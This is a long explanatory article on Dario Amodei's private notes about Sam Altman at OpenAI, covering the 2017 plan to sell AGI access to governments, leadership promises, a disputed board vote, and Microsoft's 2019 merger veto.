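# Dario Amodei's notes on Sam Altman from his years at OpenAI

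## What the notes are, who wrote them and how they became known

Dario Amodei kept private notes while he worked at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. In them he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," referring to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. The sentence became public on 6 April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had reviewed the notes.

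Nobody has published the notes in full. Only the passages the magazine quoted are public, and most people know them from extracts copied by others or from interviews the two reporters gave afterwards. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduced several of the longer passages. Anyone outside the magazine who quotes the notes is therefore quoting second-hand, from the two reporters' selection.

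The notes are of interest mostly because they might help explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Anthropic has built its name on the idea that they left over safety. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, in a feature that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, accepted that motive but added personal wounds and a contest over power and credit. Amodei, whose own motives are in question, wrote the notes while he was at OpenAI.

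### OpenAI and the people around Amodei

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches human abilities across most intellectual work, and its articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legal duty. The founders worried about what they called an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one person having sole control of such a system. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi reproduced, Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to work there. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that one of them turned down $6 million a year at Google.

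OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders, so its board had final authority. Farrow told The Verge, in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the board was designed to put safety ahead of growth and to fire an executive it could not trust to do the same. In 2019 Altman set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns, but the nonprofit controlled it and the board could still dismiss the chief executive. A part-time board learns most of what it knows from that executive, and if he misleads it, the safeguard fails without anyone noticing. A senior colleague's private record of alleged deceptions therefore matters more at OpenAI than it would at an ordinary start-up.

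Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had run Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains young companies. He moved into OpenAI's leadership after Elon Musk, until then the laboratory's main financial backer, left in early 2018. Greg Brockman, another founder, was a prolific programmer who had been one of the first employees of the payments company Stripe. He later became OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever, also a founder, was its chief scientist and sat on its board. He had turned down an offer of millions from Google to join.

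Brockman tried to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team in 2015 and failed. Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics and was working on AI at Google, changed his mind in mid-2016 because he was impressed by the people OpenAI had gathered. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, calls him a former safety lead, while the trade site Techzine, in *OpenAI CEO under fire*, calls him the former head of research. Both descriptions are right, but for different years. He ran the safety team, was research director when OpenAI began building its GPT language models, and secured a promotion to vice president of research in late 2019.

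Amodei's family had unusually close ties to OpenAI. In 2016 he shared a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with his younger sister Daniela, then a manager at Stripe, and her fiancé Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and ran a philanthropy associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good and that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and was often at the house. According to an August 2026 article in The Information, which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 published in translation as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and married Daniela in 2017, and she joined the staff in 2018, managing engineers and personnel. She later worked on safety and policy. Jack Clark, the policy director, belonged to the same circle and left with the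 Amodeis in 2020.

While Amodei was making notes about Altman, his brother-in-law sat on the board, which could dismiss Altman, and his sister was one of the company's managers. These ties gave Amodei better sources than most employees and a direct way to complain to the board. But they also made him part of a family group that Altman could reasonably see as a faction, and he formed his judgement of Altman in close company with people who shared his views on AI.

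### A habit of writing things down

Amodei made his arguments in writing. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute", in which he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale, so making a model bigger makes it smarter. The essay helped turn OpenAI's research towards large language models, according to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese account of Kevin Roose's September 2026 article in The Atlantic. Three years later, in his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote another long memo. In it he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the right mixture was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. At Anthropic he still leads largely through essays and long messages to staff.

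The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amodei often wrote memos in his San Francisco apartment on a computer with no connection to Wi-Fi or any outside network. He then printed them and handed the paper to colleagues instead of sharing a Google document, as others at the company would have done.

Judging by the rest of the article, this seems to have come from Amodei's concern about the security of research rather than a wish to hide his notes on Altman from his employer. He feared that foreign governments would break into OpenAI and steal its research, and he told one colleague that he would not travel to China because someone might kidnap him there. In 2018 he began pressing the company to check papers before publication for "information hazards", findings that could do harm if they became known. His teams kept many of their code repositories and channels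 on Slack, a workplace messaging service, closed to other staff, although people at OpenAI were used to sharing both. He also wanted colleagues to read the memos from the isolated computer, but presumably not a private file on the chief executive.

Amodei's caution predated his quarrel with Altman. In early 2016, before he joined OpenAI, he and Karnofsky debated with Brockman at the group house about how much to tell people about AI. Brockman thought the makers of such a technology owed all 300 million Americans an explanation. Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first about a subject as sensitive as the speed of AI progress. Someone with those instincts would probably have kept a careful private record whoever was running the company, so the existence of the notes alone is weak evidence that anything was badly wrong, and the case depends on their contents.

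### What is known of the notes as documents

Tech Brew reported that Amodei took over 200 pages of notes during his time at OpenAI. Other coverage gives roughly the same figure for the notes and related documents combined. A summary of a further Farrow interview, Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, mentions only "hundreds of pages of internal records", which could include Sutskever's papers as well. The difference matters because a collection that includes other people's emails and drafts would be easier to check than 200 pages of Amodei's own prose. The cautious reading is that the 200 pages include the related documents and that Amodei wrote an unknown share of them.

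On either reading, the public has seen very little of the notes. At 300 words a page, 200 pages would be 60,000 words. The New Yorker article, which covers Altman's whole career, is about 16,000 words long, according to a Lawfare podcast, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

Amodei worked at OpenAI from mid-2016 to December 2020, and the passages the magazine drew on include the 2019 Microsoft investment and quarrels among the executives some months later. 龙, following The Atlantic, reports that in the two years after a dispute over fundraising in late 2017, Amodei began to write down moments when he believed Altman had misled him. If that is right, he wrote at least part of the notes at or near the time of the events they describe. Such notes deserve more trust than later recollection, because the writer does not yet know how events will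 turn out and has less chance to tidy the account.

The published extracts do not show when Amodei wrote the notes. In one of them he describes a confrontation with Altman in which Daniela "lost it", which he could have written the same evening or a year later. The sentence about Altman himself being the problem could be hindsight as easily as a judgement made at the time, since it sums up a long experience and does not report an event. Even a note made within the hour would establish only what Amodei heard and believed, not what Altman intended or whether he had forgotten an earlier conversation.

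According to some accounts, the documents circulated quietly in Silicon Valley for years before publication. In the interview with The Verge, the interviewer said this about Sutskever's papers, saying that people in the industry passed them around without discussing them and knew them as "the Ilya memos". Applying that description to Amodei's notes would require separate evidence.

### How The New Yorker worked

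Farrow and Marantz spent about a year and a half on the article, titled "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They reported interviewing more than a hundred people, but Farrow told The Verge that the true number was well over that and that they had decided to play it down. They also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, according to WNYC Studios' interview and the episode notes to Crooked Media's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026). Sources were wary of being quoted at first, but by the end, according to Farrow, many were speaking openly.

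The notes were one of several sources for the article. For the confrontation with the Amodeis, the reporters took the opening from the notes and the ending from a person briefed on the exchange, then included Altman's objection that this was not quite how he remembered it. Combining sources gives readers a fuller picture, but they can lose track of which words Amodei wrote down and which someone recalled for a reporter years later.

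The two reporters seem to have been willing to discard material. Farrow said they spent months on lurid allegations about Altman's private life, which rivals were pushing in dossiers, and found nothing to corroborate them. He also said he left out points, even true ones, when Altman persuaded him they would look more sensational than they deserved. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he did not think of Altman as a villain when he finished the work.

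"Neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun," Farrow and Marantz wrote in the article of Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memos. They found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase that Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also quoted. They conceded that a reader might dismiss any one of them. Their examples were that Altman offered the same job to two people, gave conflicting accounts of who was to appear on a live stream, and dissembled about safety requirements. The sentence listing these examples covers both collections, so it does not show which of the three, if any, came from Amodei's notes.

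An argument from accumulated incidents holds only if each incident happened as described and the witnesses are reasonably independent. The magazine had some evidence of independence, since Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends and reached similar conclusions about three years apart. They were hardly allies, and in 2018 Amodei had even made it a condition of staying that Sutskever and Brockman not be in charge. However, they worked under the same chief executive in the same small company, and both believed that AGI was coming and could be catastrophic, a belief that makes minor evasions look much more serious. Whether each incident happened as described can only be checked case by case.

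### Three sets of papers that readers confuse

Sutskever's papers, not Amodei's notes, were behind the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023. Amodei had left OpenAI almost three years earlier. Press coverage often groups his notes with other documents. Semafor, for example, described both Amodei's and Sutskever's papers as memos by OpenAI staff, so a reader could easily conclude that the board had both when it fired Altman.

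| Papers | Writer and date | Intended readers | What they consist of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes | Dario Amodei, from his time at OpenAI (2016–2020) | Private | His account of Altman and OpenAI, possibly with related documents |
| The Sutskever memos | Ilya Sutskever, autumn 2023 | Fellow members of OpenAI's board | About seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary |
| The later messages | Dario Amodei, as head of Anthropic | Anthropic's staff | Comments on OpenAI as a competitor |

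The later messages are the easiest to mistake for the notes, because Amodei wrote them too and some became public only weeks before the New Yorker article. On 27 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, he told his employees that the deal was "safety theater", as The Information's *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026) reported the following week. In a Slack post from the same dispute, he called OpenAI "mendacious" and wrote of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". Amodei wrote that last phrase, which could pass for a line from the notes, more than five years after leaving OpenAI, while heading a competing company and during a fight over a government contract. By 6 March, Fortune was reporting his apology for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible".

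## Money from governments and promises about leadership, 2017–2018

By 2017 OpenAI needed far more money than it had. OpenAI says it realised early that year that the computing power for AGI would cost billions of dollars. Musk gave about $38 million in all, according to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). Over the following year Amodei nearly quit over a scheme to raise money from governments, then agreed to stay in return for a promise about who would run the laboratory. That promise makes sense only in light of a round of layoffs in 2017.

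Universe, an early OpenAI project to train AI agents to play games and use computers as people do, was floundering. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel, according to Hagey's account in To Vima.

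In May 2026, Altman described the same exercise at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that Musk had made Brockman and Sutskever rank researchers by their accomplishments and "take a chainsaw through a bunch" (Roth, 2026). He said the damage to OpenAI's culture lasted a long time and that Musk's departure was "a morale boost in some ways" (JBizNews, *Elon Musk Did ‘Huge Damage’ To OpenAI Culture By Ranking Engineers*). As a defendant, Altman had good reason to blame Musk, but Hagey's interviews, published before the trial, also trace the layoffs to Musk's request. Amodei seems to have held the layoffs against Brockman and Sutskever, who drew up the list.

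### How arms control became a sales pitch

In the autumn of 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise on ethics and policy. Hedley gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how to avoid a global arms race in AI. He suggested that the nonprofit could coordinate between AI companies, then between those companies and the American government, leading to something like an international regime for advanced AI. Marantz told Crooked Media that the idea was modeled on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

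Brockman thought OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman said the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. In The New Yorker's version, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, OpenAI would enrich itself by playing the powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. People inside the company called the idea the countries plan.

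Roose's article in The Atlantic says Sutskever drew up the plan with Brockman, citing five people with knowledge of it. By 龙's account of the article, the two men reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights now and use the money to build it. One person who heard the presentation compared it to a pitch for a mad start-up whose last step is that the government pays.

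The plan seems to have changed as people discussed it. According to another summary of Roose's article, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), it began as an international consortium whose members would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks, and only later became a plan for countries to pay to compete for priority access. Marantz also spoke of several versions, one of which aimed for a kind of mutually assured destruction, with every power holding an equal arsenal so that none would dare to attack.

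These versions are hard to reconcile. Equal arsenals require every power to get the same thing at the same time, while an auction for priority gives the highest bidder a lead. If Brockman was thinking of the consortium and Hedley of the auction, both could be honestly describing what they remember. But the auction would raise the most money, and OpenAI was short of money.

### Clark's prisoner's dilemma

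Clark, the policy director, told The New Yorker that Brockman's goal was to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

Suppose two rival powers are each deciding whether to fund OpenAI. The best outcome for either is to be the only one that pays, because it gets AGI first. The second best is that neither pays, the third is that both do, and the worst is that only the rival pays. Each country therefore does better by paying, whatever its rival does. Paying gets a country its best outcome instead of its second best if the rival holds back, and its third best instead of its worst if the rival pays. So both pay OpenAI and end up poorer, with neither ahead of the other. Clark said that the arrangement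 "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

A government would have felt that pressure only if it believed that OpenAI was likely to build AGI and that the government could not build its own. In 2017 few governments would have believed either. The United States could also have taken the technology without bidding for it, as Brockman and Sutskever were predicting. The plan was probably a weak way to raise money. But people inside OpenAI expected to build AGI, so they judged the plan by what would happen if it worked.

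Hedley was aghast. He said nobody disputed the premise, which he summed up as "what if we sold it to Putin?" He took Brockman's logic to be "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Landymore also highlighted that line in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. A junior researcher who heard the details at a company meeting remembered thinking the plan was insane.

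### Amodei's email of December 2017

In December 2017, Amodei emailed his objections to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. He argued that the plan would intensify an arms race instead of calming one, and that it could lead to human rights atrocities. He also thought it would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. According to 量子位, he pointed out that the buyers had very different political systems and that OpenAI might lose any control over how they used AGI. His more basic complaint was that once OpenAI traded future access to AGI for cash, it would struggle to show that it was working for all of humanity. Hagey's sources add that he saw selling to rivals such as Russia and China as "tantamount to treason" and considered quitting.

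The objections about atrocities and control apply to any version of the plan that gives authoritarian governments AGI, including a friendly consortium. The arms race objection applies mainly to the auction, since a consortium with equal access might have slowed a race, as Hedley originally hoped. Amodei's email therefore suggests that by December he understood the plan as a competitive sale.

OpenAI denies that it planned to sell AGI to governments. In April 2026 it called The New Yorker's characterisation "ridiculous" and said that people had only "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. In September a spokesperson told The Atlantic that OpenAI had briefly considered turning itself into an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. According to Marantz, Brockman replied that he had a more collaborative effort in mind and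 was never going to auction AGI to evil world powers. thezvi reads this as a claim that Brockman was not serious, but finds the reporting that he was serious more convincing.

Part of this disagreement may be about what "sell" means. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) describes a plan for access to future AGI, and 量子位 describes priority access. A company could offer such access in return for funding and still say, narrowly, that it had never thought of selling the technology itself. Amodei's objections would apply whether the plan was to sell the technology or only access to it.

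The email is the best single piece of evidence here because Amodei wrote it at the time, to the people whose plan he was attacking, and three years before he had a rival company to promote. It shows only how an opponent understood the plan, though, and a reply from Brockman or Sutskever would help settle what they meant. Farrow and Marantz also relied on "contemporaneous documents", along with several people involved, when they wrote that executives grew more excited about the idea. Farrow and Marantz do not cite Amodei's notes in that passage. Their documents may include the same email, so the two articles are not necessarily independent.

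Most of the remaining evidence is later recollection, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the matter, such as Clark, who is now at Anthropic. Marantz said that he and Farrow had worked hard to weed out stories that rivals were using against OpenAI, but that this one was different because everyone in the room agreed that some version of it had happened. Al-Sibai's *Puppet Masters* reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had heard "from multiple people" of a planned bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. His remark is hearsay, but it shows that the story was not invented for the 2026 articles.

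### Why OpenAI dropped the plan

The New Yorker credits the staff with ending the plan. OpenAI's leaders had already sounded out at least one possible donor, but they gave the plan up "later that month" after several employees talked about leaving. Roose's sources say instead that OpenAI shelved the plan once Microsoft came in as an investor.

The dates favour the staff explanation. Microsoft invested in 2019, more than a year after Amodei's email. Hagey describes an idea that people "briefly batted around", and OpenAI says it considered an international project only briefly, which would be an odd way to describe a plan still under consideration in 2019. Landymore writes that the plan lasted for months, but his article summarises The New Yorker, and the magazine's wording should count for more. Microsoft's investment could still explain why nobody revived the idea. OpenAI still needed billions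 throughout 2018, and after the investment it had much less reason to seek money from governments.

Hedley thought the threat to quit worked because Altman "would lose staff", which Hedley believed always mattered more to Altman than the risk of "a war between great powers". This is the main link between Altman and the countries plan, and it rests on Hedley's interpretation of Altman's motives. It implies that Altman had some say in ending the plan, but not that he devised it. The people who say who devised it name Brockman and Sutskever. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Altman deceived anyone. At most, he can be faulted for letting colleagues pursue the idea until he risked losing employees over it.

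In the summer of 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that the Chinese had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. Asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised one official that he would follow up and never did. Another official, who looked into the claim, concluded that it was a sales pitch. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. Like the countries plan, the pitch used fear of a rival power to raise money, and Altman made this one himself. Nothing in the published accounts connects it to Amodei's notes.

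At the end of 2017, Amodei's quarrel was with Brockman and Sutskever, so the line about the problem being "Sam himself" does not fit his position at that point. A few weeks later, he turned to Altman for protection from the other two.

### What Altman promised in early 2018

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, saying that Tesla, his car company, was developing its own AI. He and Altman had both sought to be chief executive in the early years, according to Fortune's coverage of the trial (2026), and Altman now took his place. By Hagey's account, Altman met Amodei, and the two agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman agreed.

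Amodei soon learned of another promise. In a meeting about who should report to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had given him and Sutskever permission to remove Altman as chief executive if they thought he was performing badly. Amodei felt this conflicted with what Altman had told him.

Farrow and Marantz called the arrangement with Brockman and Sutskever a "secret handshake deal". They wrote that Altman got the title of chief executive and in exchange agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. All three confirmed to the magazine that the pact existed. Altman disputed the description and said he took the job only because people asked him to. Brockman called the pact informal and said Altman had offered "unilaterally" to step down if he and Sutskever both asked. He said they had objected to the offer, which he called "purely altruistic".

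The two promises are compatible if read literally. OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive even though its part-time members were not in charge of research. Similarly, Brockman and Sutskever could have had the power to call for Altman's resignation without having any authority over Amodei's work. Altman could keep both promises as long as they never used that power.

The pact conflicted with Altman's promise to Amodei because it weakened the protection the promise was meant to give. The two people Amodei wanted protection from could remove Altman, and Altman's promise would not have bound his successor. They could then have taken charge themselves or backed someone who would answer to them. Even if they never used this power, it gave Altman a reason to keep them happy when they disagreed with Amodei, as Brockman soon did over the language models.

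If Amodei had known about the pact, he could have asked for something firmer, such as a guarantee from the board, or he could have left. He heard of it from Brockman, not Altman. The published accounts do not establish which promise came first, but either way, Altman knew about the first when he made the second. Amodei could fairly complain that Altman withheld something he would obviously have wanted to know. This falls short of lying, though it fits the later accusation that Altman told different people what each wanted to hear.

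When board members found out about the pact, they were alarmed that Altman had "essentially appointed his own shadow board". Sutskever, as a director, already had a vote on Altman's future, but the pact let him and Brockman act without the other directors. A kinder reading is that by offering to go if his two closest colleagues lost confidence in him, Altman was limiting the kind of power that worried OpenAI's founders. He may also have thought of the offer as a gesture between friends with no bearing on reporting lines. This reading would be more persuasive if he had told the board.

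It also matters whether Altman agreed to the pact in exchange for the title or simply offered to resign. In an exchange, he would have traded away the right to remove him, which belonged to the board. By simply offering, he would have gained nothing except perhaps trust. The magazine printed the description given by Brockman, who became OpenAI's president under Altman and has an interest in saying that Altman simply offered. Nobody denies that the pact existed, so testimony from Sutskever, who later turned against Altman, would be more useful on whether it was an exchange.

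The evidence for both promises comes from recollections in interviews given about eight years later. That is good enough for the pact, since all three parties admit it. The evidence for the promise to Amodei is weaker, because it was made in a private conversation and Hagey relied on employees, former employees and people close to the leaders. Neither account cites Amodei's notes, but the notes may well cover the episode, since according to 龙, Amodei was already keeping his record of Altman in 2018.

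Amodei's condition for staying was about who held power. In Hagey's account, he did not ask for a safety policy or a limit on fundraising. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* attributes the personal side of the split mainly to Amodei's relationship with Brockman. In early 2018, that side is hard to separate from the concern about safety. Amodei had just watched Brockman and Sutskever promote a plan that he thought could feed an arms race, and he would have seen keeping them out of charge as both a safety measure and a personal victory.

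As far as published accounts show, Brockman and Sutskever never used the pact. When Sutskever moved against Altman in 2023, he went to the board. He argued in his memos that Brockman should not be running OpenAI either, so a joint request was not possible.

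## The Microsoft deal of 2019 and the clause about helping a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In it, the company committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A year later, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $1 billion, Amodei put this merge-and-assist clause at the top of his safety demands. He came to believe that Altman had given it up and then lied to him about it.

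OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Suppose two laboratories are each six months from AGI and want another year for testing, but neither can take it because the other would finish first. If the one slightly behind has promised to stop and help, the leader can slow down and use the other's researchers and computers for safety work. But the leader has to believe the promise. If it suspects that an investor could stop OpenAI from keeping its word, it will keep racing, and the clause will fail before anyone proposes a merger.

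The clause was loosely worded. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough. It also promised only to assist. The word "merge" comes from the clause's nickname, although a merger would be the most thorough way to assist.

### The capped-profit company and Karnofsky's vote

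OpenAI was planning a commercial arm before it published its charter. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about the plan in March 2018 and wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had paid for open research so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit.

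As Fortune (2025) explained, Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return and would not donate billions. In March 2019 the nonprofit therefore set up the capped-profit company, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. Microsoft's multiple was 20, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial summary of the court record, so its $1 billion could return up to $20 billion. According to the same summary, the nonprofit moved nearly all its employees and intellectual property into the new company.

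A higher cap made it less likely that the nonprofit would ever receive the surplus. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic," she wrote.

Karnofsky had made a related objection on OpenAI's board. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi reproduced, he argued at the time that the conversion severely undervalued the nonprofit, and said, "I can't do that in good faith." According to contemporaneous notes, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes record his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent, which Farrow and Marantz called a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI responded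 that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and gave the magazine the minutes.

The minutes cannot settle the matter because they are the document in dispute. The notes would normally be better evidence than employees' memories seven years later, but the passage does not identify who wrote them. If Amodei wrote them, he was presumably recording what Karnofsky, his brother-in-law, had told him. Karnofsky's own words are consistent with either a no vote or an abstention, since a director who cannot in good faith approve something may do either.

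The conversion went ahead regardless. OpenAI had a reason to prefer an abstention to a recorded vote against the conversion over the price, because a charity must not part with its assets too cheaply and such a vote could have drawn scrutiny. thezvi discusses the episode under the heading "This In Particular Is Securities Fraud", which is much stronger than the magazine's wording. The passage does not connect Altman with what went into the minutes, so it is weak evidence for Amodei's complaints about him.

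### From the list of demands to the text read aloud

Under the deal, Microsoft would become OpenAI's only cloud provider and could use its technology commercially. In return it would put in $1 billion, and the terms allowed for another billion later. A former OpenAI executive told The Information that Amodei's safety team held up the investment for months in 2019. According to the translation 凤凰网 published, the team worried that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had not finished training, might already be AGI. This exasperated colleagues who wanted the new commercial business to move quickly. The executive compared the team to a priesthood.

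GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, but whether it counted as AGI mattered to the contract. In its July 2019 announcement, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years afterwards, Microsoft's commercial rights were due to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. If GPT-3 had counted, Microsoft might have been paying for a model it could not sell. That may be why the team's worry delayed the money, though the claim of a delay comes from one unnamed executive who seems to have resented it. If the executive is right, Amodei's side could slow down a deal that OpenAI badly needed, and Altman had good reason to keep Amodei content.

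Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the merge-and-assist clause first. According to The New Yorker, Altman agreed to that demand. Amodei had also tried to attach conditions to OpenAI's business in 2018, when he proposed requiring companies and governments that wanted access to AGI to respect democratic and human rights norms. Other executives rejected the idea because they did not think OpenAI could judge who met those norms. In 2020, Amodei asked for a safety veto over product releases.

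In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that the terms now included a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. When he challenged Altman, Altman said there was no such provision. Amodei pointed to the passage and read it aloud, and eventually made another colleague tell Altman directly that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he does not remember this.

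thezvi amends that to "claims he does not remember". Forgetting an argument after seven years is ordinary enough, but this one would have been unusually memorable. On the other hand, a lie about a document that both men could open would have been easy to catch, which makes it more likely that Altman had not read the terms closely or had misunderstood them. The colleague who confirmed the text could say how Altman reacted, but the passage does not name that person.

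### The veto in the court record

Documents from Musk's lawsuit make it possible to check whether the provision existed. GeekWire found among the exhibits an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 on the terms of the investment. The terms gave Microsoft a right to approve "Major Decisions", including any merger or dissolution, as well as changes to the company's structure and payments to partners. GeekWire explains that these decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (the investors), weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it had an effective veto. If that share counts the full $1 billion, the other investors together had put in less than $200 million.

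Microsoft could therefore block a merger, and the memo dates from the same month as Amodei's discovery. If Altman denied this, he was wrong, but the memo does not establish that he knew it. A rule about a majority of partners need not mention Microsoft, and Altman might have thought of it as a general protection for investors. GeekWire does not say who wrote or received the memo, and that excuse would be much weaker if it was addressed to Altman. GeekWire also does not say when the provision entered the draft, so the claim that someone added it after Altman's promise still depends on Amodei.

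The contract itself would help. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority identified two agreements from July 2019, one on joint development and commercialisation and the other a limited partnership agreement. The rule on Major Decisions presumably comes from the second. The regulator removed many of the partnership's terms from the published decision at the companies' request.

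The CMA disclosed that, until 2023, Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board but never used it. That right could have mattered as much as the veto for the merge-and-assist clause, because a Microsoft director would have had a vote on whether a rival met the charter's conditions. Amodei's complaint, as the two magazines report it, concerns only the power to block a merger or acquisition.

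People who said that Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI were also partly right. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's day-to-day business, but it could refuse a change in OpenAI's corporate form, such as a merger. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights", but that its approval rights covered OpenAI's later plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

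Musk's case ended without a ruling on any of this. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### A safer rival close to AGI

Suppose a small laboratory with a better safety record than OpenAI's has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, while OpenAI needs four. That meets the charter's typical condition, and OpenAI's board votes to stop competing and help. OpenAI could help most by contributing everything it has, including its researchers, code and trained models. Most of that now belongs to the capped-profit company, so the board proposes merging the company into the laboratory. Microsoft has to approve the merger because it is a Major Decision.

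Microsoft would have good reasons to refuse. Its capped return, its licence and its cloud revenue all depend on OpenAI staying in business, and Hood expected the cloud revenue to be worth far more than the return. If the laboratory rents its computers from Google, Microsoft would also be handing its investment to a competitor. The board might then try to dissolve the company and let the staff join the laboratory, but Microsoft could block that too. Microsoft might instead agree in exchange for rights to the laboratory's technology, but the negotiations could take six months of the two years. Until the matter is settled, the laboratory does not know whether OpenAI will join it or overtake it, so it has to keep racing.

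The veto threatened OpenAI's best means of assisting a rival, but OpenAI could still keep part of its promise. The board could stop competing by no longer training new models, and it could lend researchers to the laboratory and share safety findings, as far as OpenAI's contracts allowed. The CMA found that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue.

Amodei's figure of eighty per cent is too high as a measure of the charter's text. The charter also committed OpenAI to safety research and to staying at the cutting edge of AI, and the veto affected neither commitment. The figure is easier to understand as a measure of what he cared about. He had ranked the clause first on his list, and someone who feared a race above all would expect it to override the other commitments.

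Investors commonly want a say over mergers, which could wipe out their stake, and the CMA describes Microsoft's later veto rights as generally typical of such protections. OpenAI could have tried to negotiate an exception under which Microsoft would keep its veto over ordinary mergers but lose it if the nonprofit's board found that a safer project had met the charter's conditions.

### The Atlantic's version

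Amodei asked for something close to that exception, according to Chinese-language accounts of Roose's article in The Atlantic. 量子位 writes that he wanted the agreement to state that Microsoft could not block OpenAI from joining an institution closer to AGI. Altman agreed to take care of it, but 龙 reports that he later told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term. Amodei was convinced that Altman, in a hurry to close the deal, had conceded the point or never raised it, and had then lied to him.

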